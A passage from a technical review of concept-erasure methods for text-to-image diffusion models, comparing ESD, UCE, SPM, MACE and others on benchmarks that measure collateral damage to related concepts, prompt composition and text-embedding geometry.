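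| landscape | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |
| woman | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

"Woman" recovers half of its first component, but 32% of the target remains. "Landscape" gains 0.24 of a component it never had, even though it is still on the preserved list. Counting "woman" nine times in the objective would restore 90% of its first component but leave 58% of the target.

The vector for "woman" is 0.8 times the vector for "nudity" plus 0.6 times the vector for "landscape". Because a matrix is linear, its output for "woman" is the same weighted sum of its outputs for the other two. If "nudity" becomes zero and "landscape" stays unchanged, "woman" has to become (0, 0.6). Only the original matrix preserves both "landscape" and "woman" exactly, and it erases nothing. When the vectors of two concepts overlap, even a better solver would leave the developer to choose how much of the target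 to leave in and how much of its neighbour to lose.

Word vectors with 768 numbers give a matrix more room, so it could send "nudity" to zero and leave "woman" unchanged by using the difference between their vectors. If the vectors are close together, however, the matrix has to amplify a small difference, and any unlisted word that shares this difference will change a lot. ESD can alter many layers, so it isn't limited to a single matrix, but it faces a version of the same problem because it starts from the same word vectors.

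### Quality figures in the UCE paper

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues compared UCE with both variants of ESD after erasing nudity, again on COCO captions. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, between each edited model's pictures and the base model's pictures for the same prompts and starting noise. Zero means no difference.

| Model | FID against photographs | FID against base model's images | CLIPScore | LPIPS |
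|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.49 | – | 31.32 | – |
| ESD-u | 14.16 | 3.73 | 30.45 | 0.23 |
| ESD-x | 14.45 | 2.33 | 30.81 | 0.18 |
| UCE | 14.84 | 1.82 | 31.26 | 0.12 |

UCE changed the pictures least by every measure except FID, the distance from photographs, where the differences are too small to matter. ESD-u at the same strength has an FID of 13.68 in its own paper and 14.16 here, with practically the same base score, so rerunning the test can shift the result by half a point. UCE cut nude images by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u, and removing less probably explains part of why it changed the pictures less.

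On the ten object classes, UCE erased the target class more thoroughly than ESD-u and preserved the others better, even without a list of concepts to preserve. Recognition of the erased class fell to 2.6%, while recognition of the other classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. ESD-x would have been a fairer comparison, since it changes the same layers as UCE. Erasing all ten classes together lowered CLIPScore on COCO only from 31.32 to 31.02, but that score would hardly change if a few neighbouring concepts were lost.

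The team then tested the method's limits by erasing more and more artists from a list of 1,000 while preserving the rest. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.09 and CLIPScore 30.08, both still near the base model. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40 and CLIPScore fell to 21.06. In another test, the team erased ten artists, varied the number it preserved, and measured the effect on 100 artists who were on neither list. It had to preserve at least 500 artists to leave those 100 almost unchanged, so a short preserved list mainly protects the artists on it.

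### Choosing a replacement

One way later methods try to limit the damage is by choosing more carefully what replaces the erased concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2023) retrains the model so that the target concept produces pictures of a chosen replacement. A broader concept is a natural choice because the picture should still make sense. According to *All but One*, however, the effect spreads to concepts near the target.

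An empty or neutral replacement can make different erased concepts look alike. When Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once by mapping them all to the same empty prompt, both "garbage truck" and "cassette player" produced something like a plain background. A user who asks for a garbage truck in a busy street may be better served by an ordinary truck.

### Adapters that act only when the concept appears

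Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the model's weights alone and attach a small correction to its layers, which they call a semi-permeable membrane or SPM. If a layer computes Wx from its input x, the version with the adapter computes

y = Wx + γ × (r · x) × s

The method trains only the vectors r and s. Multiplying r by the input gives a number that sets how much of the correction s to add. The training target resembles ESD's, but it starts from a replacement concept instead of the empty prompt.

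Two mechanisms protect other concepts. During training, the method samples random points in the space of word vectors and penalises any change in the predictions for them. It favours points far from the target so that synonyms, such as "kitten" for "cat", can change as well. During generation, a gate γ scales the correction according to the prompt. Its value is either the similarity between the prompt and concept vectors or the share of the concept's word fragments that occur in the prompt, whichever is larger. For a long description of a night sky in the style of Van Gogh, the similarity is only 0.46, but the prompt contains the whole name, so the correction applies in full.

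After erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lyu and colleagues used FID to measure how much pictures of other subjects differed from the base model's. For Mickey Mouse, the FID was 129 with ESD and 28 with SPM. For "legislator", which is unrelated to cartoons, it was 55 and 7. These values are high partly because each is based on only 800 pictures, but the gap between the methods is large. FID against COCO photographs rose from 13.24 to 13.68 with ESD and stayed at 13.24 with SPM, so a service that tracked only this general score would have missed the change to Mickey Mouse.

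The damage also accumulated. As the team erased Snoopy, then Mickey Mouse, then SpongeBob, the distance for Pikachu rose from 72 to 114 to 137 with ESD and from 19 to 27 to 33 with SPM.

SPM removed Snoopy less thoroughly, however. The team used CLIP to classify each picture generated from a Snoopy prompt as showing either Snoopy or the replacement. CLIP classified 78% of ESD's pictures as the replacement, but only 20% of SPM's. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's removal sufficient, based on sample pictures.

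The gate responds to the prompt, so the correction applies to the whole picture. When someone requests Pikachu on a park bench, the gate opens and the correction affects the bench too. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to avoid this with a gated adapter that should change only the region where the concept appears.

CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, uses SPM to keep child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content out of its generator. It trains several adapters and merges them into one. According to the code's instructions, some ways of loading an adapter leave the gate inactive, which increases the effect on other concepts. A merged adapter presumably has the same weakness, since it can no longer open a separate gate for each concept. Bui and colleagues write that anyone who has the model can remove the adapter.

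### Finding the concepts that need protection

When a method explicitly preserves some concepts, the choice of concepts matters. Many methods preserve a neutral prompt such as "a photo", in the hope that this will protect other concepts too. Bui and colleagues tested this by erasing "nudity" or "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 200 pictures for each of various other concepts, and measuring the drop in CLIPScore. Erasing nudity did the most harm to "naked", "men", "women" and "person", while erasing garbage trucks harmed "boat", "car" and "bus". The neutral prompts barely changed in either case, so a penalty for changing them has little effect. When the team erased garbage trucks, preserving "road" protected other concepts better than preserving the empty prompt.

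Their method, called EAP in later work, searches for the most endangered concept as training goes on. The loss is

‖ε(target) − ε*(neutral)‖² + λ × ‖ε(a) − ε*(a)‖²

where ε is the prediction of the model under edit, ε* that of the frozen model, and a is the word whose prediction has changed most so far. At every step the method looks for a new a and then adjusts the weights to reduce the whole expression. The search covers the 50 or 100 words closest to the target in a list of 3,000 common English words.

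The team erased five of the ten Imagenette classes at once and averaged the results over four different sets of five. The classifier recognised the remaining classes in 78.0% of the base model's pictures, 55.2% of EAP's, 41.2% of ESD's and 23.4% of UCE's. Even EAP, the best of the three erasure methods, scored nearly a third lower than the base model. UCE's own paper reports 79.8%, but for erasing one class at a time.

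The word list may limit the method. The 50 candidates for "nudity" include "naked", "sexual" and "breast", as well as "nut" and "from", but not "woman", "man" or "person", which the team's own measurements had placed among the concepts at greatest risk. The edit may therefore protect some of the words it is supposed to disable. In one comparison on objects, searching CLIP's full vocabulary of 49,408 word fragments instead raised recognition of the remaining classes from 63.8% to 69.2% and weakened the erasure by less than a point.

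EAP protects the concepts closest to the target, while SPM's training concentrates on distant ones. The worked example with "woman" and "nudity" supports EAP's choice, since the nearest concepts lose the most. SPM's choice makes more sense for "kitten" and "cat", because a model that still draws kittens on request has not forgotten cats. Similarity between word vectors doesn't distinguish synonyms that should be erased from neighbours that should be kept, so somebody has to decide for each concept.

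## Removing Pikachu and losing the banana: damage to related concepts

A developer who removes Pikachu from an image generator presumably still wants it to draw bananas. Moon and colleagues looked for damage to related concepts in their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB). Using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model, they tested seven methods, six of which change the model's weights, on 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Mario and Snoopy, and three kinds of unsafe content. They left out everyday objects because few developers would want to remove them. Each concept has about 16,000 prompts.

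The six weight-changing methods include ESD, UCE and MACE. The other three are Ablating Concepts, which retrains the model to draw a chosen replacement for the erased concept; Selective Amnesia, which uses techniques for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones; and Receler, which adds small trained layers after the cross-attention layers.

### From Pikachu to fruit

For each target, HUB tests the 100 words from WordNet, a database of English words, that CLIP scores as closest to the target. Each prompt is "a photo of" followed by the word. Pikachu's list includes other cartoon characters, but also things that share only its colour or shape, such as bananas and bunnies. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so a word that scores close to "Pikachu" probably has a similar vector inside the generator, which lets the edit that removes Pikachu affect that word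 too.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the right thing after each method removed Pikachu. The team picked the first eight words by hand as examples. The last row shows how much of Pikachu remained.

| Subject | Base model | Ablating Concepts | UCE | MACE | ESD | Receler | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Lemon | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
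| Bunny | 80 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Yellow bird | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Easter bunny | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Mickey | 90 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Minion | 90 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stitch | 70 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All 100 words | 77 | 73 | 75 | 62 | 57 | 53 | 29 |
| Pikachu | 86 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 19 |

The base model drew a banana in eight pictures out of ten. After ESD erased Pikachu, the model drew one in only two out of ten, and after Receler did, in one out of ten. In the published example, the model edited with MACE still drew a banana but in the wrong colour, which suggests that erasing Pikachu also removed some of the yellow associated with it.

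With ten pictures per word, a gap of 10 or 20 points between two methods means little. The banana is also an extreme case, since Receler's average over all 100 words fell only from 77% to 53%. UCE removed Pikachu as thoroughly as Receler did and still drew the related words almost as often as the base model, so a method can remove Pikachu without losing the banana.

General image quality gave no warning. After Receler removed Pikachu, the model's FID on COCO captions was 13.27, against 13.20 for the base model.

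### Removing more usually costs more

Across all the concepts, methods that remove more of the target tend to damage more of the related concepts. The next table lists the methods from least to most thorough. The first two columns of figures give equal weight to celebrities, styles, characters and unsafe content. The third leaves out unsafe content and weights the other three equally, and the FID column is an average over the 33 concepts.

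| Method | Target still appears | Related words drawn correctly | Rest of the prompt drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 13.20 |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 13.57 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 13.78 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 50.8% | 26.53 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 56.6% | 13.31 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 54.8% | 14.17 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% | 14.99 |

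Methods that removed more of the target generally lost more of the related words. Ablating Concepts and UCE kept nearly all the related words but left the target in a quarter or more of the pictures. MACE, ESD and Receler removed more of the target but lost about half of the related words. Selective Amnesia is the clearest exception, since it did the most damage while removing less than those three. It also took by far the longest to run. Receler is a smaller exception, since it removed the most but preserved slightly more related words than ESD and MACE.

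UCE's results also vary widely between types of concept. On the ten characters, it left the target in 3% of pictures, about as few as ESD, yet it drew 50% of the related words correctly, against 33% for ESD and 58% for the base model. On unsafe content it hardly worked, leaving the target in 60% of pictures, compared with 65% before the edit. The related words were preserved there because the edit had changed almost nothing, so part of UCE's good average on related words comes from failing to erase the target.

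The methods that did reduce unsafe content also affected some surprising words. Moon and colleagues removed nudity, violence and disturbing content together from a single model. Given the prompt "a photo of baby", the base model drew a baby correctly in all ten attempts, MACE in one and ESD in none. The base model drew a recognisable machine in eight of ten attempts, while ESD and MACE never did. Across all the words related to unsafe content, accuracy fell from 61% to 12% with ESD and 13% with MACE.

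FID reflected little of this damage. MACE's average FID is almost the same as the base model's, although MACE drew only about half as many of the related words. Only Selective Amnesia has a bad average FID. Receler's average is probably too high, because its values for SpongeBob and Stitch are about twice its values for other characters and nearly identical to Selective Amnesia's. The two methods' pictures seem to have been mixed up.

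### What happens to the rest of the prompt

HUB also tests whether a model still draws the rest of a prompt after a concept is erased, such as the umbrella in a request for Pikachu holding one. Moon and colleagues call this selective alignment. For 1,000 prompts per concept, a language model listed every physical thing in the prompt except the target and wrote a question about each one. A vision-language model then answered the questions from the generated images, and the score is the share it answered "yes". The team left out unsafe content because it tends to affect the whole prompt.

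An erased model can score higher than the base model on this test. Ablating Concepts drew 60.1% of the remaining things, while the base model drew 56.4%. For Pikachu, MACE drew 73% and the base model 37%. Moon and colleagues suggest that the base model has one more thing to fit into the picture, and image generators often leave something out when a prompt names several things. An erased model scores for drawing the umbrella and loses nothing for leaving out Pikachu. A higher score than the base model's therefore doesn't show that an erased model follows prompts better in general. Erased models can also score lower. With Buzz Lightyear removed, ESD drew 30% of the other things and UCE 34%, against 54% for the base model.

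The test only checks whether each thing is present, so a bird made of wood would count as a bird. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that this failure does occur. It tested prompts that pair an erased object with one the model should keep, such as a wooden bench and a bird. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 before erasure, the kept object took on the other object's attribute in 35% of cases, according to CLIP. After erasure, this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM), and three question-answering models gave similar figures.

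The team's attention maps suggest why. Cross-attention normally ties "wooden" to the patches that are turning into a bench. With the bench gone, the word's vector still influences the image, and in the published example its influence moved to the bird. The leak was largest for size, but size is also hard to judge, since it isn't obvious what makes a doughnut large when the couch beside it is missing. The person who wrote the prompt gets an image with no bench and a bird that doesn't match the description.

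### Which neighbours suffer most

HUB's lists mix several kinds of neighbour. Amara and colleagues separated them in EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts that they presented at the ICCV conference in 2025. A language model proposed the groups, and people removed concepts that existing generators could not draw well. There are four kinds:

- animals that look alike, such as cat and tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro
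- members of one family, such as crocodile and alligator
- common pairs, such as lock and key

Each concept has more than ten prompts with ten pictures each, all from Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn, one of the five methods, trains the model against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP classified as showing the right concept.

| Method | Erased animal | Its synonyms | Similar animals | Erased artist | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
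|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87 | 90 | 85 | 72 | 69 | 89 |
| UCE | 42 | 68 | 83 | 21 | 61 | 86 |
| ESD | 25 | 51 | 66 | 15 | 40 | 71 |
| MACE | 16 | 38 | 66 | 20 | 49 | 71 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 39 | 64 | 15 | 27 | 65 |
| Receler | 8 | 20 | 65 | 9 | 23 | 58 |

A perfect method would score near zero on cats and kittens and keep tigers at 85%. UCE preserved tigers but failed to remove most kittens. Receler removed kittens best, but it reduced recognition of similar animals by about a quarter. It did the most damage to similar artists, whose recognition fell by two thirds, and to members of one family, whose recognition fell from 92% to 37%.

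UCE's 83% on similar animals also overstates how well it preserves them, because a picture can be recognisably a tiger and still be a poor one. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on human feedback, which gives higher marks to pictures with fewer distortions. When UCE erased "cat", the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4, about the same as for MACE and AdvUnlearn. Visible faults included misplaced body parts and cropped animals. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures from the base model and UCE, and generally preferred the base model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion. They saw less difference in how well the pictures matched the text.

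The damage depends on how close a concept is to the erased one, as well as on what kind of concept it is. Saha and colleagues wrote 64 prompts for each of 79 everyday objects, covering every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, including prompts that left some of these out. They used four pictures for each of the 5,056 prompts. Objects closer to the erased one were damaged more. Erasing "cup" cut the recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%, depending on the method.

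Across all the objects that should have survived, recognition fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. SPM was no better than ESD, although the SPM paper reports that SPM changed neighbouring characters far less.

These losses are much larger than those in a third benchmark, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), which erased 206 concepts and compared the effects on randomly chosen concepts with those on similar ones suggested by ChatGPT. Erasing an object such as a bicycle with ESD, MACE or UCE lowered scores for random other objects only from 94% to between 88% and 93%. The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. *EMMA* uses "an image of" followed by the object, while the other team asked for things like a small red wooden cake, which give an edited model more ways to go wrong.

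The table shows *EMMA*'s results for its four main kinds of concept. Each cell gives the percentage of random concepts that a classifier recognised, followed by the percentage of similar ones.

| Kind of concept | Base model | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94 / 95 | 93 / 86 | 92 / 79 | 88 / 75 |
| Artists' styles | 68 / 69 | 40 / 30 | 62 / 58 | 31 / 20 |
| Celebrities | 79 / 82 | 87 / 81 | 90 / 90 | 78 / 69 |
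| Logos | 44 / 39 | 38 / 33 | 37 / 35 | 31 / 27 |

The base model does about equally well on random and similar objects, so the edit causes the gap that appears afterwards. Styles are the most easily damaged. Erasing one artist with ESD more than halved the recognition of other artists chosen at random. In the ESD paper, by contrast, a panel of 13 people saw little damage to other artists' styles. That result now looks too optimistic, because *EMMA* covers 40 styles and EraseBench also found large losses among similar artists.

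Some of the measured loss may come from the classifier's own errors. The supplement to *EMMA* compares the classifier's labels with labels assigned by hand. The overlap was 0.97 for the base model but averaged only 0.68 for three erased models, whose pictures are harder to recognise. Comparisons between methods are safer, since the overlap was similar for all three.

### Protecting the neighbours brings the target back

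To limit the damage, related concepts can be added to the list that the method must preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", adding tigers, panthers and similar animals one at a time. Images of these animals improved but did not regain their original quality. Adding unrelated things such as houses and boats did not help.

As the list grew, cats gradually reappeared. This is the same trade-off as in the small calculation with "woman" and "nudity", where protecting one word brought back part of the other, but in a full-sized model.

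Choosing a better replacement was no more reliable. The team replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism", hoping to anchor related styles, but the distortions remained. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms scored 78.3 for freedom from distortion, compared with 71.9 for erasing the concept alone and 71.4 for erasing it with unrelated concepts.

### Newer methods and demographic balance

*EMMA* was presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, but it tests five methods from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show whether newer ones do better. EraseBench provides a little evidence on progress up to 2024. In its tests, AdvUnlearn and Receler, which are a year newer than ESD, remove the target more thoroughly than ESD but preserve similar animals no better and similar artists much worse.

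Wei and colleagues also reviewed nine papers that introduced erasure methods, three of them from 2025 or 2026, and reported that none tested visually similar concepts. That seems a little strict, since the SPM paper measured changes to Mickey Mouse after erasing Snoopy. Still, newer methods may not have been tested for this kind of damage, so a developer cannot assume that they avoid it.

*EMMA* also tests whether erasure changes the gender and ethnicity of the people in generated pictures. Wei and colleagues generated images from prompts about "a person", then from the same prompts with "a man" and "a woman". The bias score is the similarity of the neutral picture to the male one minus its similarity to the female one, so a positive score means that "a person" tends to look more like a man than a woman. They measured ethnicity the same way, with White people as the reference group. They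 used 15 sets of prompts for gender and ten for ethnicity, with ten pictures per prompt.

With CLIP as the measure of similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005 for gender bias, and ESD scored between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what it had erased. The paper concludes that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but its own table supports this only for gender, because ESD's ethnicity scores are all at or below the base model's. The gender result is also shaky, because with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, ESD scored between 0.046 and 0.052, against 0.051 for the base model. Scores for UCE, MACE and Ablating Concepts were above the base model's in some cases and below it in others.

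Wei and colleagues note that small average changes can hide visible changes in particular pictures, so it makes sense to look at pictures as well as scores, but their figures do not establish a general shift. OpenAI's experiment with filtered training data, after which the prompt "a ceo" produced almost exclusively men, is much stronger evidence of demographic harm from a safety measure.

### Is some of the loss intended?

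HUB counts the loss of a neighbouring concept as damage even if the developer would rather not generate that concept either. Mickey Mouse and Stitch, for example, are on both its list of words near Pikachu and its list of concepts to remove. A company that erases Pikachu for fear of a copyright claim would have little reason to mind if its model also drew Mickey Mouse less often. Similarly, removing Mickey Mouse with ESD, UCE, MACE or Receler also completely removed Minnie Mouse, who belongs to the same company.

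EraseBench also includes a group of sensitive concepts whose neighbours are acceptable in some settings and unwelcome in others. It counts the Venus de Milo as a neighbour that should survive the erasure of nudity, and boxing as one that should survive the erasure of "fight", but the operator of a children's service might want to block either.

The objection doesn't explain the overall pattern, though. Three of the eight words in the Pikachu table are characters that somebody owns (Mickey, the minion and Stitch), and ESD cut their average from 83% to 27%. The other five are fruit, animals and the Easter bunny, and their average fell from 86% to 40%. Receler left the two groups at 7% and 12%. The sample is small, but the ordinary things were damaged nearly as much as the protected characters. Elsewhere in HUB, other concepts with no owner were damaged too. After ESD removed Mickey Mouse, "king"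 went from seven correct pictures to none, and after it removed Van Gogh, "Darwin" went from nine to one.

In EraseBench, the similar artists include Vermeer and Cézanne, whose work has long been out of copyright. The objection is strongest for celebrities and logos in *EMMA*, where every similar concept is another real person or brand. But recognition of similar logos fell by about as much as recognition of random ones, so there is little extra loss to explain.

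Accidental damage to related concepts is also an unreliable way to remove them. After ESD erased Pikachu, the model still drew Mickey in three out of ten pictures, and after UCE it drew him in five out of ten. A company that needs Mickey removed has to erase him separately, which damages the concepts related to him.

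## Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4: damage that standard scores miss

Removing Pikachu from an image generator can damage its images of bananas because both are yellow. Nudity has no such link to a green banana and a brown dog, so a model edited to remove nudity should still handle a prompt for those two objects. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of prompt on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both used harmless prompts that combine objects, colours, numbers and positions, and compared the results with the FID and CLIPScore values that erasure papers usually report.

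### Sixteen methods on harmless prompts

Koma and colleagues tested 16 methods of removing nudity on T2I-CompBench++, and 12 of them also on GenEval, leaving out any prompt that named the erased concept. They tested one method, ResAlign, in two versions, one tuned to protect quality and the other to remove more nudity. They measured removal as the share of images without nudity on 200 I2P prompts, which was zero for the base model. The base model's FID was 17.87. The last two columns give the change from the base model's average score on each benchmark.

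| Method | Nudity removed | FID | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | +1.2% | −4.1% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.04 | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| ResAlign (quality) | 100% | 18.49 | −2.8% | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | 17.71 | −3.5% | −5.4% |
| RECE | 97.5% | 17.78 | −5.1% | – |
| ResAlign (removal) | 100% | 18.66 | −5.7% | – |
| Receler | 95.0% | 18.18 | −6.7% | −4.3% |
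| EAP | 93.0% | 17.46 | −6.7% | −8.6% |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | 18.19 | −7.8% | – |
| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | −10.5% | −11.1% |
| RACE | 84.5% | 19.10 | −14.9% | – |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | −16.6% | −15.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.48 | −36.6% | −10.2% |
| SalUn | 100% | 22.97 | −48.2% | −70.2% |
| Scissorhands | 100% | 49.49 | −63.2% | −96.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 73.11 | −83.7% | −96.5% |

Most of this damage barely changes FID. AdvUnlearn raised FID only from 17.87 to 18.48 but lowered the average T2I-CompBench++ score by 36.6%. The quality version of ResAlign has almost the same FID, 18.49, but lowered the average score by only 2.8%. EAP, Forget-Me-Not and RECE have a better FID than the base model but a worse compositional score.

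FID rose clearly only for SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, which had perfect scores for removing nudity but had largely stopped following prompts. Koma and colleagues report that SalUn and Scissorhands repeatedly produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, while EraseDiff placed a generic figure in the middle of the picture regardless of the layout in the prompt.

AdvUnlearn lost much less on GenEval than on T2I-CompBench++, and a developer who ran only GenEval would have ranked it level with ESD. The difference in prompts probably explains the gap. The GenEval colour test in this study asks for one coloured object, and AdvUnlearn lost 8% on it. The colour prompts in T2I-CompBench++ mostly name two objects with a colour each, and AdvUnlearn lost 52% on those. According to Koma and colleagues, AdvUnlearn often ignores the first object when a prompt names several.

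### Layout and colour break first

SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff lost nearly all their skills, so their results help little in identifying which skills are most fragile. The next table shows the average change across the other 14 models, alongside figures for three individual methods.

| Skill in T2I-CompBench++ | Average of 14 models | UCE | ACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (left, right, above, below) | −26% | −22% | −31% | −56% |
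| Colour | −15% | −2% | −2% | −52% |
| Texture | −12% | +6% | +9% | −46% |
| Counting | −9% | −4% | +1% | −50% |
| Depth (in front, behind) | −8% | +1% | −2% | −21% |
| Several skills in one prompt | −7% | +1% | −2% | −30% |
| Actions and other relations | −2% | −1% | −2% | −5% |
| Shape | +5% | +16% | +6% | −32% |

Layout scores fall the most, even for the two methods that look harmless on average. UCE gains 1.2% overall because its gains in shape and texture outweigh its loss on layout. However, the base model scored only 0.117 on layout, so a small absolute drop becomes a large percentage. GenEval's position test has the same weakness. ACE's 15.4% loss there is consistent with a fall from 13 correct pictures to 11, which could easily be chance.

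The two-object test in GenEval is firmer evidence, because the base model passed it 35% of the time. UCE passed 27% of the time, ESD and MACE 24%, and AdvUnlearn 20%. Each of these models still passed about 90% or more of single-object prompts. They can still draw a dog, but they are more likely than the base model to leave it out when the prompt also asks for a banana.

The apparent improvement in shape probably comes from a low baseline measurement. Koma and colleagues measured 0.326 for the base model, while Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.38 with the same benchmark and model. Compared with 0.38, the 14 models' scores would be about 10% lower on average, not 5% higher.

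Koma and colleagues describe "actions and other relations" as the most stable skill, but that stability is also suspect. T2I-CompBench++ scores the category with CLIPScore, which may be the least sensitive of the benchmark's measures. EraseDiff kept 64% of its score there while losing 97% of its score on colour.

### The same problem in TIFA

Yousaf and colleagues tested fewer methods but looked harder for the cause. Their main measure was TIFA, and they also ran GenEval without the position test. The last column below shows the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over five prompt sets. One is the sexual part of I2P, and the other four were designed to get around defences.

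| Model | TIFA | GenEval | CLIPScore | FID | Nudity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
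| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to map unsafe prompts to the vectors of distant safe ones, is the clearest case of a misleading FID. Its FID is a point better than the base model's, but its TIFA score is 4.7 points worse.

Yousaf and colleagues say that CLIPScore misleads in the same way, but their table only partly supports this. CLIPScore does understate the losses. DES fell by 4% on CLIPScore and 6% on TIFA, and AdvUnlearn fell by 10% and 17%. But both scores rank the nine models in the same order, so a developer who had only CLIPScore would still have picked the right method from this list.

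CLIPScore does worse within a single model. DES lost 13 points on food and about one point on spatial relations, but its CLIPScore was close to 0.30 in every category. Yousaf and colleagues calculated CLIPScore by category only for DES's pictures, however, so these scores do not show how far each category had moved from the base model's score.

Losses were larger on longer prompts. The team took 100 prompts from DPG-Bench, averaging 66 words, and used GPT-4o to score the images. The base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES scored 21% below the base model, compared with 6% below it on TIFA.

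### Prompts that move closer together

DES, AdvUnlearn, SafeCLIP and SafeR-CLIP all retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged. Yousaf and colleagues suspected that this training disturbs the vectors of harmless prompts, and took two measurements to check.

The first is how spread out the vectors are. For B harmless prompts with vectors z₁ to z_B, each scaled to length 1, and their average z̄, the spread is

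S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

The spread ratio is the edited encoder's spread divided by the original encoder's. A ratio below 1 means the prompts have moved closer together. The denoiser was trained on the original positions, so if "two dogs" and "three dogs" move closer together, it has a smaller difference to tell them apart by.

The second measure concerns which prompts are close to which. For each prompt, the team lists the K most similar prompts before and after the edit and calculates

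J = (number of prompts on both lists) / (number of prompts on either list)

With K = 5, a prompt that keeps three of its five neighbours scores 3/7 (0.43), and one that keeps four scores 4/6 (0.67).

DES had a spread ratio of 0.80 and an average overlap of 0.52. AdvUnlearn had a spread ratio of 0.71, an average overlap of 0.50 and a much lower TIFA score.

The usual safeguard in these methods does little to prevent this. It penalises the angle between each harmless prompt's vector and its original, one prompt at a time, so small movements that draw the vectors together can add up. For example, two prompts whose vectors are 60° apart have a spread of 0.25. If training turns each vector 5° towards the other, the penalty for each is only 1 − cos 5°, or 0.004. But the vectors are now 50° apart and the spread is 0.18, so the ratio is 0.71, the same as AdvUnlearn's.

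### What the correlations establish

With DES, TIFA scores fell more in question categories whose prompts had contracted more. Across the eleven categories, the loss had a correlation of −0.86 with spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food was the extreme case, with a spread ratio of 0.68.

These correlations are strong, but they rest on eleven points from one method. A standard 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.54 to −0.96, and a single unusual category such as food can strongly affect the results. The correlations also can't establish what caused what. Whatever in the training disturbed the food prompts could have separately shrunk their spread and spoiled their pictures.

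Contraction can be at most one of several ways to damage composition, because MACE has a slightly worse TIFA score than AdvUnlearn even though it doesn't move the prompt embeddings. MACE changes the denoiser's cross-attention matrices and leaves the text encoder as it was. Yousaf and colleagues accept that their repair does not carry over to methods like MACE.

### SAGE: two extra terms in the loss

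An experiment that changes the spread is better evidence than a correlation, and the team's repair amounts to one. SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) is DES with two additional loss terms. The training data are 6,911 pairs of a sexual prompt and a safe counterpart. The full loss is

L = L_safe + λ₁ L_each + λ₂ L_spread + λ₃ L_neighbours

L_safe pulls unsafe prompts towards safe vectors, and L_each is the prompt-by-prompt safeguard. Both come from DES. The new terms work as follows.

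L_spread = max(0, S_original − S_edited) penalises only contraction, so it is zero if the prompts spread out further than before. When the team penalised changes in both directions, average remaining nudity in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, presumably because the encoder had less freedom to change.

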